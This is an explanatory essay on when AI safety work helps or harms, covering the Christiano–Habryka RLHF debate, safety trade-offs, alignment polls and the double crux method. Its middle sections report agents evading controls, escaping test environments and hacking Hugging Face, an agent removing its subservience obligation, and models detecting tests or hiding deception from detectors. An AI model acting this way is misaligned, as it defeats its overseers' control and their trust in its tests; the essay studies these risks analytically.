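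Christiano asked how much total investment there would be in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He supposed that the total varied by about 50% depending on the year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. The success of products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to be responsible for 8% to 20% of that for its share to be $10 billion.

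Christiano replied that he hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, and he was "probably happy to agree". They came close to agreeing without learning anything new about ChatGPT, because they had been dividing the same figure by different totals.

Their agreement still depended on Habryka's guess about the total, which another commenter thought was much too high. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, that would pay for about 55,000 people at each, which seemed implausible to the commenter because their entire workforces were around 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter put the major companies' combined investment nearer $50 billion. $10 billion would be 20% of that total, a share Christiano had not accepted.

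### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% increase in investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated the delay at 8 to 16 weeks.

Most of this gap came from one assumption. Habryka expected much of the extra money to go directly towards building AGI, and guessed that it would therefore speed things up three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka then added time for further investment that the first round would attract, and for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. He admitted to "huge uncertainty" about the guess behind his multiplier. Someone who wanted to narrow the dispute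 in 2023 could have studied where the new money was going, which would have been easier than settling what would have happened without RLHF.

They also disagreed about how much any single event matters. Christiano described this as a persistent difference between them. He tends to think "fundamentals matter more", whereas Habryka tends to see events as contingent and random. If better models and cheaper computing made an AI boom almost inevitable, the public was going to notice AI sooner or later, and Christiano thought the release of GPT-4 would have drawn their attention if ChatGPT hadn't. But one chatbot can change a great deal if a boom depends on which product catches on and who is frightened by it. Someone's view on this affects their answer to nearly every other question in the dispute, including whether somebody else would have built RLHF.

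Christiano at first tried to rule out Habryka's view by arithmetic. He argued that investment also depends on Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI and many other things, and that if each had an effect as large as Habryka was claiming, together they would explain far more variation than exists. He later corrected himself, because the variances of independent causes add up, not their effects. If total investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter noted that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. If a company needed both of its founders to exist, each can claim all of its impact. Habryka's $10 billion effect is therefore possible, but the arithmetic doesn't show that ChatGPT had an effect that large.

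### How much good would the research have to do?

The estimates in weeks measure only the harm. To apply the break-even test from the previous section and find how large a benefit would equal that harm, we need to measure the benefit in weeks too. We can say the research is worth *w* weeks if people who care about safety would accept AGI arriving up to *w* weeks sooner in exchange for what the research taught them. The research is good on balance if *w* is greater than the number of weeks by which it brought AGI forward.

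Both estimates also concern the release of ChatGPT, which succeeded only partly because of RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, while Christiano attributed much less. The table shows the break-even benefit under three assumptions. The three-quarters in the last row is an invented figure for the share of the harm that an overhang or another developer would have caused anyway.

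| Assumption | Using Christiano's 1–4 weeks | Using Habryka's 8–16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF caused all of ChatGPT's effect | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF caused half of it | 0.5–2 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| Half, and three-quarters of that would have happened anyway | 1–3.5 days | 1–2 weeks |

Neither gave a value for *w*. Christiano wrote that the work had "significant value" and listed ways it had helped, but didn't express any of them in weeks. Habryka didn't say how large a benefit would have satisfied him. Without that number, nobody can tell whether their disagreement about the harm mattered to the verdict. In the first row, both should call the research good if it was worth 20 weeks and bad if it was worth three days. Their estimates guarantee opposite verdicts only if it was worth between four and eight weeks.

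So the belief that Habryka called the likely crux may not have been a crux for Christiano. Even if he had accepted that ChatGPT would have failed without RLHF, he would have blamed the research for speeding up AI by one to four weeks, and he could have thought its benefits outweighed that. In a footnote added to the post long afterwards, he guessed that his whole involvement in RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also doubted that people taking notice of AI earlier did much harm, and thought it might even have been good.

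The post does contain something closer to a crux, which is some critics' belief that training on human evaluations can never produce safe advanced AI, however much researchers improve it. Christiano said that to the extent this was true, it would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF", largely because most of the benefits would then not be real. He didn't believe it. Nearly all the arguments he had heard applied only to systems beyond human level, and nobody knew how far beyond. He thought existing arguments could support a 50% probability, but not 90%, that models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He had predicted at the start of the post that disagreements about RLHF would depend on background beliefs like these, but his long exchange with Habryka was almost entirely about business and investment.

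Counting in weeks also leaves out part of what worried Habryka. He feared that ChatGPT had drawn in more competitors, and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AGI companies and harder to regulate. Another commenter suggested that large companies might welcome regulation because they can afford to comply with it and smaller rivals can't. To express Habryka's worry in weeks, someone would have to decide how many weeks of delay a less crowded race was worth.

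### The Sydney episode

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Users found that it went by the name Sydney and that in long conversations it could become hostile or declare its love for them. In *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, Willison highlighted a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI without the RLHF used for ChatGPT and rushed it out to beat Google.

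Habryka took this as evidence for his side. He argued that, if Branwen was right, Microsoft had tried the next best method for a few months and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. A commenter answered that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. For example, Sydney kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot model did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. Branwen pointed out another difference, which was that Sydney could read live search results and users were deliberately planting text on the web to influence it. Habryka thought poor data was a plausible explanation, but he offered to bet that further supervised training without RLHF would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

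Later reports supported much of Branwen's account. Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing it without more training. On 1 March 2023 a Microsoft executive, Mikhail Parakhin, wrote that the chatbot's new modes used models with different fine-tuning and RLHF, which fits Habryka's prediction. But Microsoft had also limited the length of conversations and kept the chatbot online throughout, so "unviable" was too strong.

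Sydney is good evidence that a rushed chatbot without RLHF could embarrass a large company. It is weaker evidence about Christiano's claim, which concerned what a patient company could have achieved with supervised training. It also shows that a company under enough competitive pressure would release a chatbot without RLHF, though much of that pressure came from ChatGPT.

### Evidence since 2023

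Early in 2023 the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, a record for a consumer app. Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. The news made a large effect on investment more likely, but it didn't show how much of ChatGPT's popularity was due to RLHF.

Developers have since found simpler ways to train on human preferences, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning (*Large Language Models*, 2026). *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO scored 0.72 against 0.53 for standard RLHF on generating film reviews with a given sentiment, and −0.20 against −0.26 on summarising posts (higher is better in both cases).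 *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* reports that DPO had become a standard alternative for open-weight models by 2026.

This gives Christiano some support, because it suggests that the reinforcement learning in RLHF was not essential. But DPO still needs people to compare answers, and its inventors derived it in 2023 by rewriting the mathematical objective of RLHF. So DPO can't show that imitating good dialogues would have been enough in 2022, or that anyone would have thought of DPO without RLHF.

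A later remark by Dario Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI and went on to co-found Anthropic, counts more against the research. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, he said that the whole reason for scaling up OpenAI's language models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. In the 2023 thread, Christiano had treated RLHF separately from what he called the big argument for harm, which was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models. If Amodei's account is right, the two are hard to separate, and some of the acceleration due to larger models should be attributed to RLHF research. That acceleration could be much greater than any that came from ChatGPT's popularity, and neither side included it in their estimates in weeks. Its size depends on when somebody else would have scaled up the models.

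## Other beliefs that turn a safety project from helpful to harmful

Christiano and Habryka argued mostly about speed, but researchers who set speed aside still disagree about whether a given project helps or harms. They may disagree about how people react when AI fails less often, who will give an obedient AI its orders, or whether partly solving alignment is better than not solving it at all. The numbers in the worked examples below are hypothetical.

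### Fixing failures and losing warnings

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. It includes debate, one of the methods that Christiano expected to build on RLHF. In a comment thread under a post about this research, one critic guessed that work on debate makes a catastrophe more likely. On this view, debate fixes the visible failures in current models, so developers and governments overestimate how much the danger has shrunk. They push ahead faster, trust AI in untested conditions, and stop pressing for stronger measures or an international agreement. Then a more capable system fails in a way that debate never addressed, and nobody can undo the damage.

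The critic worried more about careful, well-informed people being slightly overconfident than about reckless companies. Officials might also see several companies' safety teams working on the same method and conclude that experts think it is good enough.

A defender of the research replied that this argument would count against almost any safety work, since some dangerous failures always remain. The defender argued that removing some failures lowers the risk unless people compensate by behaving more dangerously, and that engineers in other fields, such as car safety, mostly ignored that possibility and still reduced the risk. The critic agreed about those fields but thought AI was different, because companies can build it without understanding it, each generation can do new kinds of things, and the worst failure may allow no second attempt. The critic's verdict also depended on the threat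 model. The critic expected debate research to do good if the danger was people misusing AI to cause a moderate disaster.

The two also meant different things by compensation. The defender meant people taking more risks because they feel safer. The critic also counted the stronger measures that people never adopt because a weaker one has reassured them. The defender called this an opportunity cost and thought it was small, mainly because much stronger measures didn't seem achievable. The critic asked whether "not achievable" meant a 15% chance of success with great effort or a 1% chance.

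Whether a fix helps or harms can depend on how likely continued failures are to frighten people into strong measures. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and a fix would cut it to 16% but nobody would then adopt strong measures. Without the fix, failures continue, and there is a probability *q* that they frighten people into measures that cut the chance to 10%. The risk without the fix is then 20 − 10*q* per cent, which is below 16% only if *q* is above 0.4. If *q* is 1% or 15%, the fix is worth making.

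A pessimist might put the chance of a catastrophe at 90%, and think the fix would cut it only to 88% while strong measures would cut it to 10%. Leaving the failures alone is then better whenever *q* is above 2.5%, so a *q* of 15% favours leaving them and a *q* of 1% favours the fix. A belief about politics can therefore be a crux for someone who thinks current methods achieve little, but may not change the decision of someone who thinks they achieve a lot.

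### What the failures of 2026 led to

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

Events in the weeks before the break-in support the critic. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents (models that act on their own over many steps) using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this behaviour was. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had made a new board and were attacking Hugging Face. The repair removed a sign of the deeper problem without solving it. But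 the episode is also a reason not to rely on warnings, since this one was visible for weeks before anyone with authority understood it.

Once OpenAI did understand, it slowed down. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It did this both because of the incident and because it had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads on hold until they could meet stricter security requirements, so in Astra's case it acted on signs of a dangerous ability without waiting for an accident.

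In September OpenAI published six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Then, on 20 September, another agent escaped its test environment and sent queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training again. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for every stage from training to deployment, including isolated test environments, alignment tests and close monitoring.

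Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and cited the hackings, according to a report from The Hill quoted in Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026). Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

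OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). By early December the bill had not become law.

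So visible failures did make a strong response more likely. By December they had led to two pauses in training, some costly new safeguards and a bill. A defender of oversight research could add that OpenAI spent the pauses fixing its systems, which is the kind of work the critic distrusts. The critic could answer that there would have been less pressure to do any of this without the break-in. To test this, someone could compare companies whose agents failed in public with companies that found similar faults privately. If both tightened their controls by the same amount, publicity adds little. It would also matter whether the stricter rules last after the news coverage ends.

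People also have to believe a warning for it to help. Some researchers suspect that much of the evidence of misalignment comes from models playing the part of a misaligned AI because the test seems to call for it. A member of the team behind a July poll on alignment controversies said the Hugging Face break-in could fit that explanation, since the model was being asked to hack, but that it fit equally well with a model seeking reward by any means. Lawmakers who think the model was playing a part may be less alarmed.

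A developer can avoid much of the trade-off by fixing a failure and publishing it, which reduces the danger while still warning others. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If outsiders could read those documents, they would learn about problems that had not yet caused an accident.

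### Who gives an obedient AI its orders

Much safety work aims to make AI follow its operator. This guards against an AI takeover, because an AI that does what it is told won't seize power for itself. But an obedient AI could also help its operator seize power. A group that wants to take over a country has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. With enough capable and obedient AI, it may need very few of them, so making AI obedient can also remove a check on the people in charge.

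Commenters took both sides in a June poll (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, 2026). Dawn Drescher wrote that control, meaning safeguards that keep an AI in check whatever it wants, seemed safer and easier than alignment, though less reliable. Drescher liked it as a stopgap that could provide a few extra years. Paolo Bova pointed out that if alignment means serving users' intentions, AI will help users do whatever harm they intend. Bova was writing about the treatment of animals, but the same reasoning applies to a coup. In a July poll by the same research group, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), one respondent thought the field invested far too little in preventing extreme concentrations of power and too much in preventing scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers.

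Suppose some work on AI obedience lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raises the chance that a small group of people seizes lasting power from 3% to 8%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the work does harm, because it removes four percentage points of risk and adds five. It breaks even if a seizure by people is 80% as bad as an AI takeover. Someone who expects an AI takeover to kill everyone and a dictatorship to leave most people alive will probably support the work, but someone who thinks both would permanently ruin the future will oppose it.

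Respondents to the July poll disagreed about this. One argued that AI would create so much wealth that rulers would gain nothing by keeping everyone else poor. Another replied that a ruler might be sadistic, or that any small group in control of superhuman AI might lose its sense of right and wrong and then make its values permanent.

Researchers can more easily study how much the chance of a seizure of power rises than how bad a seizure would be. They could test whether models refuse their own developer's orders to rig an election or conceal a crime, and investigators could find out how many people at a company can change a model's instructions without anyone else noticing. The number of rival companies with comparable AI also matters, because a group with the only obedient AI could do much more than one of ten groups that have it.

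One response is to give AI good values of its own, so that it would refuse to help a tyrant. In a note on its July poll, CaML wrote that good values might make an AI easier to correct and limit the damage if people lost control of it, but might also make losing control more likely. One respondent feared an AI that would override people's current wishes for their own good. Operators can also find it hard to tell a principled refusal from a dangerous malfunction. A compromise would be an AI that obeys all but a few narrow kinds of request, such as requests to help someone evade constitutional limits on their power.

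For now, AI isn't reliably obedient. One of the six incidents Forlini reported involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient". Work on obedience therefore still has plenty of takeover risk to reduce, but this doesn't show how much the work would help a would-be dictator.

### Whether partial success is better than none

People who agree that alignment is hard may disagree about whether getting part of the way helps. In an online exchange around the turn of 2026, one researcher argued that piecemeal engineering can reduce risk only if humanity gets lucky, and that such work can easily backfire. Another replied that in complicated situations, the chance of success tends to follow an S-shaped curve as effort increases. Extra effort achieves little at either end, where success or failure is almost certain, but many things help in the middle. Someone who thinks the outcome is in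 real doubt should therefore expect ordinary engineering to be useful.

The first researcher put the chance of a catastrophe below 50% and still distrusted engineering. These views can be consistent, although the second researcher found the combination strange. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI will turn out safe almost regardless of what anyone does, and a 30% chance that disaster is almost unavoidable. The overall probability of disaster is then about 30%, but extra effort makes little difference in either case. Whether the work helps depends on how much extra effort reduces the risk, which can't be determined from the overall probability alone.

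A similar dispute, raised in the June poll, is whether an AI that shared most human values would keep them after reflecting on them. Max Clarke answered that "partially aligned" has no real meaning here, because an AI's values either settle into a stable, aligned state or drift until almost nothing worthwhile is left. Peter McCluskey thought research on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) had given a decent outline of how partial alignment could last. Bova doubted it would last, because an AI that keeps learning on the job will meet many situations in which principles lose out to profit.

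If Clarke is right, a method that gets an AI most of the way to human values achieves nothing on its own, but it may still create false confidence that a system is safe. A developer who sees good results on current models may then give the next one more freedom, which would make the project harmful. If McCluskey is right, the same method could keep an AI tolerable long enough for people to improve it. Researchers could look for evidence by letting partly aligned models learn over long periods and measuring whether their values drift, though results from weak models might not carry over to much stronger ones.

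Writers who study s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, also worry that an AI built to care about people and suffering could cause more suffering than one with a random goal. The AI with a random goal might wipe out humanity, but it would have little reason to create suffering minds. An AI built to care already has the relevant concepts, so a small mistake could be terrible. For example, a sign error could turn "minimise suffering" into "maximise suffering". A coding error of this kind once led OpenAI to train a version of GPT-2 towards the outputs people liked least. Another AI could also extort a system that cares about preventing suffering by threatening to cause it.

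A safety researcher who disagreed compared the problem to darts. The bullseye is a very good future, parts of the board around it are terrible, and missing the board scores zero. Helping someone who would otherwise miss the board could do harm, because the dart might land in a terrible part. But this researcher expected developers to hit the board anyway, since they will naturally try to give AI human-like concepts. In that case, better aim would help. The table shows how much this conclusion depends on that assumption.

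| | Bullseye | Near miss | Off the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly off the board, without the research | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Mostly off the board, with the research | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Mostly near misses, without the research | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Mostly near misses, with the research | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Suppose a bullseye is worth 100, a miss off the board 0, and a near miss −*N*. In the first pair of rows, the research changes the expected value by 10 − 0.1*N*, so it does harm if *N* is above 100, meaning a near miss is worse than a miss off the board by more than a bullseye is better. In the second pair, the change is 10 + 0.1*N*, so the research does good however bad a near miss would be. The crux is whether the research replaces misses off the board or near misses. The writer who raised the worry wasn't persuaded even assuming the dart would hit the board, since the worst areas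 might be close to the bullseye.

Researchers could test this by deliberately introducing errors while training small models to care about something, then checking whether the models end up indifferent or opposed to it. Developers could also reduce the risk of a near miss by aiming for an AI that does limited tasks and defers to people, without trying to give it the whole of human values. But that would bring back the question of who gives the orders.

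### How many people hold these views

CaML's July poll is one of the few attempts to count opinions on such questions. First, 14 researchers privately rated 14 statements on an 11-point scale. CaML then put those statements and one more to readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, and received 1,444 votes. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports the average answers on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

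The wider community averaged −1.2 and the panel +1.2 on whether extra work on s-risks is more important than extra work on existential risks, the largest gap between the two groups. The panel's answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Only 3 of 73 community respondents thought that work on s-risks was on track. When CaML asked the community whether compassion should be among the traits that alignment promotes, 89% agreed.

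CaML recruited most of the panel from people concerned with s-risks. One commenter estimated that about half of the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, which is far from typical of alignment researchers. So the gap on s-risks probably reflects who was on the panel more than how expertise affects people's views. Wording was also a problem, as one respondent said their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms.

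Most of the statements concern beliefs or priorities. The one that came closest to judging a kind of work was "the backfire risks of AI values alignment outweigh the expected positives". CaML published no figure for it, and at least one respondent thought it was about whether aligned AI would turn out better than unaligned AI. The comments on both polls are more useful than the averages because they include some of the reasoning behind people's answers.

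### Publishing interpretability research

The researcher who distrusted piecemeal engineering made an exception for interpretability, which studies a model's internal activity to work out what is happening inside it. Interpretability and agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems work, were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to them. They were unsure whether RLHF, evaluations and almost all governance work were good, bad or neutral on average. They valued attempts to understand something fundamental about intelligence, partly because people would know in advance if such an attempt had worked. The researcher on the other side thought that every part of AI safety, including the more scientific parts, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that safety work as a whole substantially reduced the risk.

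Doing the research and publishing it are separate projects. When a company publishes its results, outsiders can check them and search other models for hidden loyalties. But publishing also helps anyone who wants to build more capable models sooner, and it could show a government how to remove whatever makes a model refuse its orders.

Published methods may also stop working. In CaML's poll, 84% of the community agreed that deceptive AIs would evade interpretability tools. The panel averaged +0.4, close to neutral. One panel member expected evasion only if developers put strong training pressure on models or gave AI a large role in training its successors.

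A developer can use a published deception detector as an alarm, investigating whenever it finds signs of deception. Or it can train the model until the detector stops finding them, which may teach the model to hide its deception. Suppose publication is worth +3 if developers use the detector as an alarm and −2 if they train against it. By the break-even formula, publishing is then good if the chance that they use it as an alarm is above 2/5. Experiments that train models against a detector and then look for deception by other means could provide evidence, as could companies' disclosures about their training methods.

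The researcher with the dartboard suggested sorting safety publications into two groups. Those in the first group help on some plausible views and do no harm on any, so researchers can simply publish them. Those in the second help on some views and do harm on others, so researchers should look for ways to rewrite them without the dangerous part. The writer worried about s-risks accepted that both groups exist but thought almost all current technical work belonged in the second, while the researcher thought most belonged in the first. They agreed that this was their crux. Two people could work through this disagreement paper by paper, unlike a general argument about whether safety research backfires.

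### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had given the models fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept trying, and some looked for answers in other people's systems.

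So testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. But evidence about the same kind of danger, Astra's hacking ability, helped persuade OpenAI to slow down, and a company that never tested for it might have learned of it only after release. The break-in is a strong argument for better isolation and for letting agents give up on impossible tasks, but a weaker one for not testing at all.

False assurance is harder to fix. Some models can detect tests and behave differently during them. One respondent to CaML's July poll thought benchmarks could easily do more harm than good by creating a false sense of security. Another distinguished tests of behaviour from tests of ability. A model that recognises a behaviour test can behave well for the test. In an ability test, it can hide a skill, though it isn't obvious that it would, and it can't fake a skill that is easy to check, such as proving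 a theorem.

Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time, and the developer always adds strong precautions after an alarming result and never does after a reassuring one. A dangerous model is then released without them 30% of the time. If the developer would have added the precautions more than 70% of the time without the test, the test does harm, because reassuring results lead the developer to skip precautions it would otherwise have taken. For a developer that would otherwise take no precautions, the same test is a large improvement.

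If the developer acts on only half of the alarming results, the test leads to precautions for 35% of dangerous models, and the break-even point falls from 70% to 35%. A critic and a defender of capability testing may therefore agree on a test's accuracy but disagree about what the developer will do with the result. They could learn more by checking how often developers have delayed a release after a bad result and how often developers have dropped a precaution after a good one.

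## Double crux: searching for a shared deciding belief

When Habryka named "the likely crux" of his argument with Christiano, neither checked whether it was a crux for both. Double crux is a way of deliberately searching for a belief that, if revised, would change either person's mind about the disagreement. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, was teaching the technique by 2015. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director, later wrote it up for the public.

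Double crux divides the labour by having each person say what would change their own mind. This can save a lot of time when both people want the right answer, because people know their own beliefs far better than their opponents do. In an ordinary argument, each person guesses what the other's view depends on and attacks that, while hiding the weak points of their own view.

### The steps

The method that CFAR published runs roughly as follows:

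1. State the disagreement. One person may think yes and the other no, or one may be 60% confident and the other 90%.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms and pick a specific case, preferably a choice between actions. "How much of our next $10,000 should go to research?" is easier to answer than "Is research more important than advertising?"
3. List what would change each person's mind. It helps to do this separately at first, so that neither copies the other.
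4. Compare the lists and look for a belief that appears on both and that the two people disagree about.
5. Test it. Each person imagines learning that they are wrong about the shared belief, and checks whether their original view really changes.
6. Repeat the process on the shared belief, until they reach something they can look up or measure.

Sabien counts a double crux as a success if both people accept the same if-then statements, for example that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. The two may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they now know what evidence to look for.

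According to CFAR's write-up, both people must accept that they might be wrong, assume the other is arguing in good faith, believe the question has an answer, and be curious about what it is. One person can try the technique on someone who has never heard of it, but an angry opponent asked for the reasons behind their view may suspect a trap.

Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, later reduced it to four moves for a facilitator in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*. The facilitator restates the first person's reason until that person is happy with the wording, then asks whether they would change their view if the reason were false. Next, the facilitator asks the second person whether they believe the reason, and whether they would change sides if it were true. In Tyre's deliberately silly example, two people who disagree about drinking tea finish all four moves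 in a minute and find that their disagreement depends on whether tea causes cancer. In real conversations, each move can take 15 minutes. Tyre likes to set aside at least four hours, most of it spent calming people down and working out what they mean.

### An invented dispute

Suppose Nadia and Tom advise a foundation that funds a training programme for new AI safety researchers. Nadia thinks the programme reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Tom thinks it increases the risk, because many graduates take jobs making AI more capable. To make their disagreement concrete, they ask whether the foundation should renew the grant next year.

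Nadia and Tom each list what would change their mind. Nadia would change hers if most graduates went into capabilities work, or if the good ones would have gone into safety without the programme. Tom would change his if most graduates stayed in safety. After ten minutes, they seem to have found a double crux in the share of graduates who go into capabilities work. Tom guesses 60% and Nadia guesses 15%, and the programme could find out by writing to its former students.

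Then they test it with specific numbers. Nadia would oppose the grant if the figure were 60%. Tom expected 60%, but he finds that he would still oppose the grant if the figure were 30%. He would support the grant only if the figure were below 10%, whereas Nadia would support it at anything up to 50%. If the figure is between 10% and 50%, they will still disagree about the grant even after they agree about the graduates.

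Nadia and Tom disagree about how much harm one capabilities researcher does relative to the good one safety researcher does. If every graduate goes into one field or the other, Nadia's break-even point of 50% implies that the harm equals the good, while Tom's 10% implies that the harm is nine times as large. So they repeat the steps on that ratio. Tom says he would lower his a lot if AI companies could easily have hired someone nearly as good, because the graduates would then be adding little. Nadia thinks companies can easily find such replacements, and would raise her ratio if she learned that they couldn't.

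This may well be a real double crux, but the conversation stalls here because nobody can observe whom a company would have hired instead, just as nobody could observe a world in which Christiano's team had not developed RLHF. Nadia and Tom could get some evidence by asking recruiters how close their second choices were. They have also learned, before anyone has paid for a survey of graduates, that it would settle the matter only if the result was extreme.

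Other conversations stall sooner, because the shared belief only restates the dispute. This would have happened if Nadia and Tom had picked "the graduates do more harm than good", which both would have called decisive. It did happen to Tyre and a practice partner, who disagreed about whether advertising was bad on balance and found that their crux was how bad its bad effects were.

Some people refuse to imagine that one of their beliefs is false. When asked what they would think if vaccines did cause autism, many will only repeat that vaccines don't. Tyre agreed that this kind of imagining gets harder as people get upset. It is also harder in public, because admitting that a claim would change your mind can sound like endorsing the claim.

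A dispute can also turn into a philosophical one. A commenter on *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* described two discussions that started from a practical question and ended up being about how to add together different people's welfare, even though everyone involved was a utilitarian. Others replied that finding the real source of a disagreement is a success, even when nobody can resolve it. That may be true for friends who have plenty of time, but it doesn't help a foundation that has to decide on a grant within days.

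### Lewis's objections

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, the defender of precise credences, argued that double crux looks for a shared deciding belief that rarely exists. A well-considered view on a hard question usually rests on many reasons, as with the project that had four separate points in its favour. In one of Lewis's examples, no single argument decided for him whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, was doing good work. If few people have a crux on such a topic, pairs who share one must be rarer still.

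CFAR had partly allowed for this. Its write-up says that if each person has something like eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, they should say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. But it doesn't explain how to carry on, and Lewis thought having many such reasons was the normal case.

He also pointed out that cruxes can be lopsided. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether MIRI's research was good. If Lewis lost, he expected to think much better of MIRI. If Shulman lost, he might reasonably go on thinking well of it, because his opinion had other support. The result of the bet was therefore a crux for one of them and perhaps only a consideration for the other. (Their disagreement was about the quality of the research, which is a different question from whether it made AI more or less dangerous.)

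Another complaint was that double crux pays too much attention to people changing sides. Someone who goes from 99% confident to 51% has learned far more than someone who goes from 51% to 49%, but only the second has changed sides. This problem matters less when judging a project than when debating whether God exists, because a funder eventually has to say yes or no, but it still matters when deciding how much money to give. CFAR lets people look for cruxes about degrees of confidence, but Lewis replied that if any change in confidence counts as changing one's mind, every consideration becomes a crux.

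Finally, Lewis suspected that the benefits people reported came from good manners. Two people who are humble, curious and willing to change their minds will probably have a useful conversation whatever method they use. *Musings on Double Crux*, which is sympathetic to the technique, lists many skills it may require, such as noticing when you are arguing to win and letting the other person back down without embarrassment. If people need most of those skills before they start, it is hard to say what the search for a shared crux adds.

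Lewis proposed a way to check whether people were finding real cruxes. If someone says they would not believe a conclusion unless a certain premise were true, they should not rate the conclusion as more probable than the premise. A person who is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad, but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession, can't be treating the recession as strictly necessary. Lewis offered to bet, at odds of five to one in the other side's favour, that more than a quarter of the cruxes reported by people trained in the technique would break this rule.

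But the rule is too strict for cruxes in the ordinary sense. Suppose the same person would be 95% sure that the tax rise was bad if it caused a recession and 40% sure if it didn't. Their overall confidence is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40% = 73%, which is higher than their 60% confidence in the recession. If they learned that there would be no recession, they would drop to 40% and change sides, so the recession is a crux for them even though it breaks Lewis's rule. A better test is to ask people for both conditional figures, or to tell them whether the belief is true and see if they change sides.

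### What Lewis would do instead

Lewis based his alternative on how very good philosophers argue. Each person lists the considerations that most influence their view. Together they rank these by how far discussing each one would move their views, given how much they disagree about it and how open they are to changing their minds. They start at the top of the list and move on when the next item looks more promising. Sometimes they decide it would be quicker to go away and read.

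Nadia and Tom could do this without a shared deciding belief. They might spend half an hour on how easily companies can replace the graduates they hire, then turn to Nadia's question, which was not on Tom's list, of whether the good graduates would have gone into safety anyway. Neither would expect to change the other's mind in an afternoon.

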